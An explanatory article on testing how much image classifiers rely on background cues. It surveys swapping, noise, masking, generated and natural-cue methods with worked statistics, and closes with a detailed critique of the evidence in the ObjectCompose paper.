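Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce the gap. According to *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), vision transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, had larger gaps than ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which finds the object and masks the rest of the image early, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points. On bird images with swapped backgrounds, models that masked the background only in their final features stayed at around 76% accuracy even with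 a perfect mask, compared with 86.2% for the paper's model. Information about the background had presumably spread into the features at the bird's position before the masking.

*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* describes a useful set of networks for checking any such test. It includes 24 ready-made classifiers and 48 that the researchers trained, using six architectures, four versions of ImageNet-9 and two random seeds. Some of those 48 learned from images in which the background predicts the class and others from images in which it doesn't, so a sound measure of reliance should distinguish the two groups.

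### What 1,000 pairs can show

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 pairs of images, each with one image on a same-class background and one on a random background, and a classifier gets 90% right with the same-class backgrounds and 80% right with the random ones.

| | Right on random background | Wrong on random background |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on same-class background** | 770 | 130 |
| **Wrong on same-class background** | 30 | 70 |

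The random backgrounds lost 130 correct answers and gained 30, so the gap is (130 − 30)/1,000, or 10 points. If *b* is the number lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here the standard error is √(160 − 10)/1,000, or 1.22 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 7.6 to 12.4 points. Treating the two sets of images as unrelated would give a wider interval, from 6.9 to 13.1, because it ignores that an object that is hard to classify on one background tends to be hard on the other.

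McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired answers, uses only the 160 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. If random backgrounds didn't change overall accuracy, losses and gains would be about equally common. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 100²/160 = 62.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The gap between the two accuracies doesn't show how many answers changed. In this example, 16% of the images went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The same two accuracies could have produced any figure from 10%, if the classifier corrected none of its mistakes, to 30%, if it corrected all 100 and made 200 new ones. The 16% also excludes images that the classifier got wrong in both versions but labelled differently. If this happened for 25 of the 70 images it got wrong both times, the predicted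 class changed for 18.5% of all the images.

A count of changed answers needs a baseline, because swapping one pond for another can also change the answer in a doubtful case. The researcher should make a second same-class version of every photograph and count the answers that change between the two same-class versions. If 6% change, the 16% is less impressive, but still 10 points higher.

The wrong answers also help show why the classifier failed. With nine classes, each image has eight possible wrong answers, so if the 130 lost images were spread evenly over them, about 16 would get the class of the new background. If 90 do, the classifier is evidently responding to what the background shows. If only 16 do, the odd combination of object and background may have confused it without suggesting any particular class.

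The researcher should also report both the average change in margin and the average absolute change, because rises and falls can cancel in the first. Margins from different networks aren't directly comparable, because doubling all the weights and constants in a head doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Dividing each network's changes by its typical margin on the control images makes the comparison fairer.

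The interval above assumes 1,000 different objects. If the researcher instead puts 100 objects on ten pairs of backgrounds each, results for the same object will be correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times larger, and the interval widens to about 4.4 to 15.6 points. Resampling whole objects, with all their backgrounds, accounts for the correlation without a formula. The resulting interval still describes only one trained network, so a claim about a training method also requires testing several networks trained from different seeds.

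### Adding noise to the object or the background

A researcher can also disturb the background instead of replacing it, and measure how much accuracy drops. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*. They used RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes whose objects they had paid workers to outline. They added random noise to the pixels of either the object or the background, at seven strengths, with ten repetitions of each.

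Some networks cope with noise better than others wherever it falls. The researchers therefore compared the two accuracies with a normalised score, *relative foreground sensitivity*:

RFS = (*a*<sub>bg</sub> − *a*<sub>fg</sub>) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

Here *a*<sub>bg</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the background, *a*<sub>fg</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the object, and *ā* is their average. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

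Suppose one network scores 80% with noise on the background and 60% with noise on the object. The average is 70%, so RFS is 0.20/(2 × 0.30), or 0.33. A network more robust to noise scores 95% and 85%, which gives 0.10/(2 × 0.10), or 0.5. Its RFS is higher even though its two accuracies are closer together, because accuracies that average 90% can differ by at most 20 points, and these differ by half of that.

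All the networks classified clean RIVAL10 images with over 90% accuracy, but their RFS varied widely. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image meant to mislead the network, had the lowest RFS. SimCLR, which learns its features without labels, had the next lowest. RFS also varied by class. Ships and birds had low scores across several networks, and for many individual photographs, noise on the background harmed classification more than noise on the object.

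Moayeri and colleagues also checked whether Grad-CAM would have led to the same conclusions. They kept the parts of each map with at least half the maximum heat and measured their overlap with the object's outline. The average overlap was similar across networks, despite the large differences in RFS. The attack-resistant ResNets had the lowest RFS, yet their maps aligned well with the object. Someone choosing a network by its heatmaps would therefore have missed the differences found by adding noise.

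The maps agreed with the noise test better on differences between classes than on the ranking of networks. Among the maps with unusually little heat on the object, the researchers found some that highlighted water behind ships and branches around birds. Ships and birds were two of the classes with low RFS. So the maps helped to suggest which part of the background mattered, even though they were a poor way to rank networks.

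The disagreement about networks doesn't prove that the maps were wrong. A pond with a little noise still looks like a pond, so adding noise tests how a network handles a damaged background. A network might ignore what the background shows but still make more errors when noise is added to it. RFS also compares sensitivity to the object with sensitivity to the background, so a network that relies heavily on both can have the same score as one that responds only weakly to either.

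### When the edit causes the change

Painting the background grey, white or black is the easiest edit, but the result is unlike any ordinary photograph. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, showed that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of fill. On VOC12, a set of photographs of everyday objects, a ResNet-18 scored 95% on the original images, 75% with white backgrounds and 46% with textured ones. The objects were the same in both cases, so neither drop alone measures the effect of removing the background. A blank fill also has no same-class control, because a plain white background isn't specific to any class.

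Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study a more systematic fault called *missingness bias*, in which blanking out regions of an image tends to shift predictions towards certain classes. They trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans and then blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour. The prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Over many scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided the central patches most likely to contain a tumour.

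To measure it, researchers blank out patches at random and compare how often the network predicts each class before and after. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of class *c* on whole images and *q*<sub>c</sub> is its share on masked ones, the bias is

Σ<sub>c</sub> *q*<sub>c</sub> ln(*q*<sub>c</sub> / *p*<sub>c</sub>)

If the network predicts "tumor" for 50% of whole scans and 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2 ln(0.4) + 0.8 ln(1.6), or about 0.19. If the two percentages were equal, the bias would be zero. Hiding real evidence of tumours would also make the network predict "tumor" less often, so a positive value isn't proof of an artefact.

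Sridhar and colleagues got inconsistent results when they filled the masked parts of an image with an average colour. Their remedy is to add a small layer that adjusts the logits, fitted so that the network gives the same answer for a masked image as for the whole one. This may be reasonable for someone who wants steadier explanations. But in a test of whether a classifier relies on the background, fitting the layer on images with masked backgrounds would be a mistake, because it would remove the change in the prediction that the test is meant to measure.

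A mask can also reveal the object it hides, as when a black silhouette of a duck keeps the duck's shape. Xiao and colleagues' network trained on the larger nine-class set recognised 55.8% of objects when a black silhouette covered them and 34.0% when a black rectangle did. The rectangle also covers more scenery, so shape may not account for the whole difference. Rectangles can also provide information about the object. A network trained on objects against black, with no scenery to learn from, scored about 23% on background-only images, probably because the size of the rectangle is a clue to the class.

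Image generators, such as the one used to repaint photographs in *ObjectCompose*, can produce more natural scenes than cutting and pasting, but they can also redraw the object's edges, change its colour or add something new. Xiao and colleagues avoided them for this reason, pointing out that a generator used to fill a hole in a picture of a flower may have learned to put an insect there. Copying the original object's pixels back onto the finished picture prevents changes to the object, though the lighting may no longer match. People who don't know the purpose of the test should then look for extra objects. The researcher should discard both images of any pair in which they find one, and report how many pairs were discarded.

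Generated images, like pasted ones, need a control image with a new background of the original kind, made by the same generator. *Concept Regions Matter* includes a benchmark of 33,000 generated images based on 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. The paper reports CLIP's loss of accuracy relative to the original photographs, so its figures combine the effect of the new backgrounds with any effect of the generator.

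Even a flawless edit can remove helpful context, which matters most when the object is small. Sehwag and colleagues left out objects that filled less than 5% of the image, as well as those that filled more than 70%, where little background remains to change. They kept 31,801 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Researchers can also test people on the edited images. If people lose as much accuracy as the network does, the background gap reflects how hard the objects are to recognise out of context and is little evidence of a flaw in the network.

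### Photographs that contain only the cue

Using unedited photographs avoids some of these problems. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) collected ordinary photographs that show a suspected cue without the object it usually accompanies, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, graffiti without a freight car or eucalyptus without a koala. If a classifier labels the empty feeder "hummingbird", the feeder alone was enough to produce that label.

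The researchers found the cues by looking for patterns in a network's features that raised a class's logit. One person judged whether each pattern showed the object or something else, and a second person checked the results. This left 322 cues in 230 ImageNet classes. The researchers then gathered 75 photographs for each of 100 of these cues and published the collection as Spurious ImageNet.

Each classifier is scored by AUC, which for the hummingbird class is the chance that a real hummingbird photograph gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.803 over the 100 classes when trained on ImageNet alone, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, including flags and bird feeders, are classes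 in the larger version, which may have helped the network distinguish them from the objects. The best fine-tuned network in the main comparison reached 0.921.

These scores don't measure how often feeders fool classifiers in general, because a photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already mistaken it for the object's class. The collection is good for finding weaknesses, but any ranking based on it puts those four classifiers at a disadvantage, since their mistakes helped to select the images.

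An empty feeder also has no class of its own among the 1,000 that the classifier must choose from, so "hummingbird" may be the best label available. The photographs of bees on a feeder are stronger evidence, because "bee" was an option and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird". But a network that labels every empty feeder "hummingbird" might still recognise a sparrow at the feeder, so testing the cue alone doesn't measure how much it matters when the object is there.

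Neuhaus and colleagues argue that using real photographs is better than masking or adding noise. They say masking leaves the object's shape or hides too much of the scene, and adding noise requires expensive outlines. Real photographs do avoid these problems, but the methods measure somewhat different things.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank fill | Effect of losing the background | Unlike the training images | Several fills, and equally large masks elsewhere |
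| Noise | Effect of damaging the background | Scenery remains partly recognisable | Equal noise on the object |
| Swapping | Effect of a different background | Cut edges and unlikely scenes | Another background of the same class |
| Generation | Effect of a different background in a smoother picture | May alter the object or add another | Same generator, same kind of background |
| Natural photographs of the cue | Whether the cue alone triggers the class | Depends on how people choose the photographs | Photographs with neither cue nor object |

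Swapping backgrounds, with a same-class control, is the best default test of how much a classifier relies on the background. Natural photographs are a good second test because they can show that the problem also occurs in unaltered pictures.

### X-rays without the lungs

With medical images, researchers can vary the test by removing the region that a doctor would examine. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of convolutional network on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays. One version was complete, two lacked the lungs and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, one version used the precise outline of the lungs and the other used a rectangular box around them.

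The network trained on complete X-rays detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were missing from the images. Its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the images showed only the precisely outlined lungs.

This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the fluid lies between the lung and the chest wall, and a tight outline may have left it in the images "without lungs". Consistent with this, the AUC rose to 0.91 when the network received everything inside the box. Networks trained and tested with the whole box removed provide stronger evidence, since they still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia with most of the relevant region gone.

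Sourget and colleagues also gave 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without the lungs included 35 cases of disease, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing. The comparison with the networks is rough, because the resident saw few images of each kind and lacked information that doctors normally have, but it suggests that the networks were using something that isn't part of an ordinary diagnosis.

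The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, a network trained on isolated discs separated sick from healthy eyes perfectly, which it could do from the size of that area alone. Masks that follow the anatomy can therefore reveal the diagnosis through their size, and masks of a fixed size are safer.

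They also made a t-SNE plot of the features from the network trained on complete eye photographs. Photographs without the disc overlapped with the complete ones, while photographs of the disc alone formed a separate cluster. The researchers point out that the network's AUC did not follow this pattern, so the overlap is not good evidence that the disc hardly matters. They suspect that the features reflected how similar the pictures were, since a photograph without its small disc shares most of its pixels with the original, while a photograph of the disc alone shares very few.

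## Judging a published claim: the ObjectCompose figures

The ObjectCompose paper contains t-SNE plots, Grad-CAM maps and a test with changed backgrounds, so a reader can compare what each supports. Malik and colleagues base their main argument on the test. In a short part of the appendix, they use the plots and maps to support a conclusion about how classifiers reach their decisions. MBZUAI, where most of the researchers are based, reports that the work won an award at a computer vision conference in Hanoi.

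### How the images came about

ObjectCompose first runs two existing programs on a photograph. FastSAM outlines the object, given its name, and BLIP-2 writes a caption. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then fills in everything outside the outline according to a text prompt, starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of 20 steps.

The generator works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns back into pixels. The published algorithm has no step that copies the object's original pixels onto the result, so the object may come out slightly changed.

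The prompt determines the first four kinds of background. It can be the class name, BLIP-2's caption, a colour ("a vivid red background") or a texture ("distorted textures in the background"). For the fifth, adversarial backgrounds, the researchers search for one that makes a classifier fail.

ObjectCompose starts with about 30,000 ImageNet validation images that seven classifiers mostly got right, and it later tests those same classifiers. It drops images with no clear boundary between object and scenery, such as a mountain tent with a mountain behind it, and then keeps only those with an especially accurate outline of the object. This leaves 5,505 images in 582 classes. The main results use 1,000 of these, two from each of 500 classes.

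The seven classifiers' high accuracy on the originals is largely a product of how the images were selected. If the selection had kept many doubtful images that these networks only happened to get right, almost any edit would have lowered their scores. That doesn't seem to be the main problem, because three ConvNeXt networks that played no part in the selection averaged 99.22% on the 5,505 originals. The images are easy for networks trained on ImageNet. Classifiers have smaller margins on harder photographs, so the same backgrounds might change more answers there.

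### The t-SNE plots

One set of plots shows features from ordinary classifiers, and another shows features from CLIP. Malik and colleagues observe that the features shift noticeably as the backgrounds differ more from the originals, and that images of the same class seem to cluster less clearly. They take this as a sign of "a significant correlation" between changes in the background and how the model makes its decisions.

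The paper does not report the perplexity, feature scaling, starting positions, seeds or number of runs. It also does not name the layer or state whether the original and altered images went into the same run. Their positions can be compared only if they did. The paper does not compute a correlation, so "significant" has no statistical meaning here.

Even if the shift is real, the generator may have caused part of it, since every altered image passed through the same decoder. Measuring the distance between each image and its altered version in the original feature space, with the caption-guided images as a baseline, would settle this. Much of the shift also may not affect the head's output. To check, the researchers could multiply each shift by the differences between the head's weights, which gives the change in margin.

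The weaker clustering is more relevant to the decision, because no linear head can separate classes whose features are thoroughly mixed. But ResNet-50's features can't have mixed very much, because it still classified 88.2% of the 1,000 test images correctly on colour backgrounds and 85.5% on textured ones, choosing among 1,000 classes.

The appendix also gives a better measure of feature shifts than the plots. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) summarises each set of images by the average and spread of their features in a standard network, and measures the distance between two summaries. Compared with ImageNet's validation images, the colour backgrounds scored 31.65 and the class-name backgrounds 35.05, so the colour images were slightly closer to ordinary photographs. Yet the class-name images were easier to classify, with the seven classifiers averaging 95.84% on them and 85.19% on the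 colour images. FID uses a different network's features and compares whole sets instead of pairs, so this comparison is only weak evidence about any one classifier.

### The Grad-CAM maps

The heatmaps come from a ResNet-50 and cover caption-guided, colour, texture and adversarial backgrounds. Malik and colleagues conclude that the new backgrounds "significantly shift the attention of the model". ResNet-50 has no attention layers, so "attention" can only mean the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. ResNet-50 suits Grad-CAM because averaging the gradients doesn't distort a map from the network's last convolutional layer. However, Malik and colleagues don't report whether they used that layer, which class the maps explain, how they scaled the colours or how they chose the examples.

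The missing class matters most for the adversarial images. ResNet-50 got 98.5% of the 1,000 originals right but 2.0% of the adversarial versions, so its predicted class changed for at least 96.5% of the pairs. If the maps explain the predicted class, nearly every adversarial pair shows evidence for two different classes. With caption-guided backgrounds, the same calculation gives a minimum of 4.6%, so the problem is probably much smaller there, unless the researchers picked photographs that the network got wrong.

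The adversarial maps are also weak evidence of how the network treats an ordinary pond or forest. The search for adversarial backgrounds used a ResNet-50 too, and changed the scenery until that network failed, so heat on those backgrounds is expected.

A better comparison would use a random sample of photographs and one colour scale. For each pair, the researchers could make signed maps of the difference between the correct class's logit and the logit of its strongest rival on the altered image. They could then report how much of the change in that difference came from cells over the scenery and how much from cells over the object.

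### The accuracy figures

The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly.

| Background | Average of seven ImageNet classifiers | ResNet-50 alone | Average of seven CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.71 | 98.5 | 77.43 |
| Class name | 94.70 | 96.7 | 81.59 |
| Caption | 91.08 | 93.9 | 71.49 |
| Colour | 83.37 | 88.2 | 59.14 |
| Texture | 81.55 | 85.5 | 58.88 |
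| Adversarial | 21.65 | 2.0 | 32.87 |

The 13.64-point drop emphasised in the paper's introduction is the difference between the texture backgrounds and those of a rival benchmark, ImageNet-E. It measures how much harder the new images are than ImageNet-E's, not how much the classifiers rely on the background.

The caption-guided images make a more useful comparison. They went through the same outlining, generation and decoding as the others, but their prompt describes the original scene. The classifiers lost 6.6 points on them, perhaps because of flaws in the edit, differences in the new scenery or both. Compared with the caption-guided images, accuracy was 9.5 points lower on the texture images and 7.7 points lower on the colour images. All seven classifiers did worse on texture than on captions, by between 4.4 points for ResNet-152 and 20.8 for ViT-T, a very small vision transformer. Without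 ViT-T, the average difference between texture and captions is 7.7 points.

The researchers tried four colour prompts and four texture prompts, and state that the main table reports the worst of each. The appendix gives the results for every prompt on all 5,505 images, where the classifiers' accuracy averaged 92.13% with captions. Accuracy was 88.96% with the mildest texture prompt and 80.23% with the harshest, so texture lowered it by a further 3.2 to 11.9 points, depending on the wording. The average further drop over the four texture prompts was 7.2 points. For colour, the further drop ranged from 4.2 to 6.9 points. Every prompt had an effect, but the 9.5-point drop for texture describes a bad case.

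Malik and colleagues also hid the object and tested networks on the background alone. The CLIP models got 20.10% right on the original backgrounds and 24.62% on the caption-guided ones, but only about 6% on the colour and texture ones. The caption-guided backgrounds therefore carry at least as much information about the class as the originals, which makes them a control similar to a same-class background in a swapping test. The further loss of accuracy on texture backgrounds is reasonable evidence that the classifiers rely on the background.

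The missing scenery may not explain all of that further loss, because a busy texture can also camouflage the object, as the researchers acknowledge. They ran FastSAM again on the altered images and compared the new outlines with the old ones. The two overlapped by at least 80% (shared area divided by combined area) for 91.02% of the texture images, so FastSAM rarely lost the object. This is evidence against camouflage as the main explanation, although a classifier may be easier to confuse than FastSAM.

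The figure for the caption-guided images was only 69.56%. A caption usually names the object and a texture prompt doesn't, so the generator may sometimes have extended the object or painted another one nearby. A second duck would help a classifier label the image "duck", but a distorted one would make the task harder, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

### When a new background helps

CLIP scored higher with class-name backgrounds than with the originals, 81.59% against 77.43%. The researchers' project page, *Evaluating Resilience of Vision-Based Models on Object-to-Background Compositional Changes*, gives 80.5% for the class-name backgrounds because it lists a lower score for one of the seven models, but that is still a rise. Malik and colleagues suggest that the rise may occur because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret the prompt. That might make the pictures especially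 easy for CLIP to classify.

A simpler explanation is that a prompt such as "a picture of a duck" makes the generator add things associated with ducks. With the object hidden, CLIP's accuracy rose from 20.10% on the original backgrounds to 34.59% on the class-name backgrounds. In the same test, the accuracy of DINOv2 networks, which learn from images without captions, rose from 38.98% to 54.70%. The extra clues therefore also help networks trained without CLIP's text encoder.

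The shared encoder may still contribute. EVA-CLIP, a family of models trained by an improved version of CLIP's method, had room to improve but scored about the same with class-name backgrounds (91.66%) as on the originals (91.74%). Whether or not the encoder contributes, the class-name images are a poor control for the editing, because the background reveals part of the answer.

The accuracy of CLIP-style models also depends on how the captions are worded. The largest EVA-CLIP model scored 95.84% on all 5,505 original images and 88.33% on the versions with colour backgrounds. When the researchers added the background to the captions, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", accuracy on the colour versions rose to 92.95%. They take this as evidence that unwanted objects did not cause the loss. That is fair for the answers the new captions corrected, since any unwanted object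 would still have been in the picture. The rise also shows that more than half of this model's loss depended on captions that didn't fit the new images.

### Adversarial backgrounds

The most dramatic number in the table, 21.65%, is the weakest evidence of what the classifier ordinarily relies on. To make an adversarial background, the researchers start from the caption and adjust both the numerical form of the prompt and the partly finished picture for 30 rounds, each time in the direction that most increases ResNet-50's error.

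Suppose a duck's margin is 5 and ordinary backgrounds change it by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Only about one background in 3.5 million would then change the answer, so a test with random backgrounds would find almost no effect. A search that follows the network's gradients could still find one of these rare backgrounds. If the object is unchanged, finding one proves that the network relies on the background for that photograph. But the search measures how far someone can push the network, so it would take a test with ordinary scenery to measure how much the scenery usually matters.

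The fall in accuracy from 91.08% with captions to 21.65% does show that the search itself caused most of the drop. The six classifiers that the search didn't use also averaged only about 25% on these backgrounds, so their effect doesn't depend only on peculiarities of ResNet-50. (The paper's tables differ on whether ResNet-152 or DenseNet-161 scored about 14%, but the average is nearly the same either way.) DINOv2 networks were much more accurate, at 68.93%.

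### A check for the rival method only

Malik and colleagues also checked LANCE, a rival method that edits photographs by changing words in a caption. LANCE had lowered the seven classifiers' accuracy from 97.71% to 85.38%, but it can alter the whole picture, including the object. The researchers therefore hid the background in both the originals and LANCE's versions. Accuracy was then 84.35% on the originals and 71.57% on LANCE's versions. With no background visible, the 12.8-point difference must come from changes to the object or its outline. This difference is about as large as LANCE's whole effect, so LANCE's images are poor evidence about backgrounds.

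The paper doesn't report accuracy on ObjectCompose's own images with the background hidden, only on the originals and LANCE's versions. For ObjectCompose's images it hides the object instead, which measures how well a classifier can identify the class from the new background. The researchers already had the outlines, so hiding the background would have been easy. If accuracy with the background hidden stayed near 84.35% for the caption and texture images, the edits would have left the objects recognisable. If it were 84% for captions and 78% for texture, about six of the 9.5 points might come from damage to the object. The researchers' examples and the FastSAM overlaps suggest that most objects survived, but neither measures how well a classifier recognises them.

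### What each kind of evidence permits

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| t-SNE plots with unreported settings | "In these plots, images with new backgrounds lie apart from the originals." |
| Paired feature distances, with a control for the generator | "The new backgrounds change the features by this much." |
| A few Grad-CAM maps with no stated class | "In these examples, the highlighted regions differ." |
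| Signed maps for one fixed pair of classes, on a random sample | "This much of the change in margin comes from cells over the scenery." |
| Accuracy compared with the originals | "The edited images are harder to classify." |
| Accuracy compared with a control from the same generator, with objects checked | "The classifier relies on the background, and this change costs it this much accuracy." |
| Backgrounds optimised to cause errors | "Some backgrounds can make the classifier fail." |

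The ObjectCompose accuracy results come close to the sixth row, and would reach it if the masked-background check came out well. The appendix's conclusion could then read as follows:

Seven classifiers were tested on 1,000 photographs that are easy for ImageNet classifiers. Their average accuracy was 91.08% when a generator repainted the background from a caption of the original scene, and 81.55% when it painted the most harmful of four textures. This suggests that the classifiers rely partly on the background, although changes to the objects may account for some of the difference. In t-SNE plots, the features of the altered images shift and the classes look less distinct. In selected Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-50, the highlighted regions change. Neither change has been tested for a connection to the loss of accuracy.
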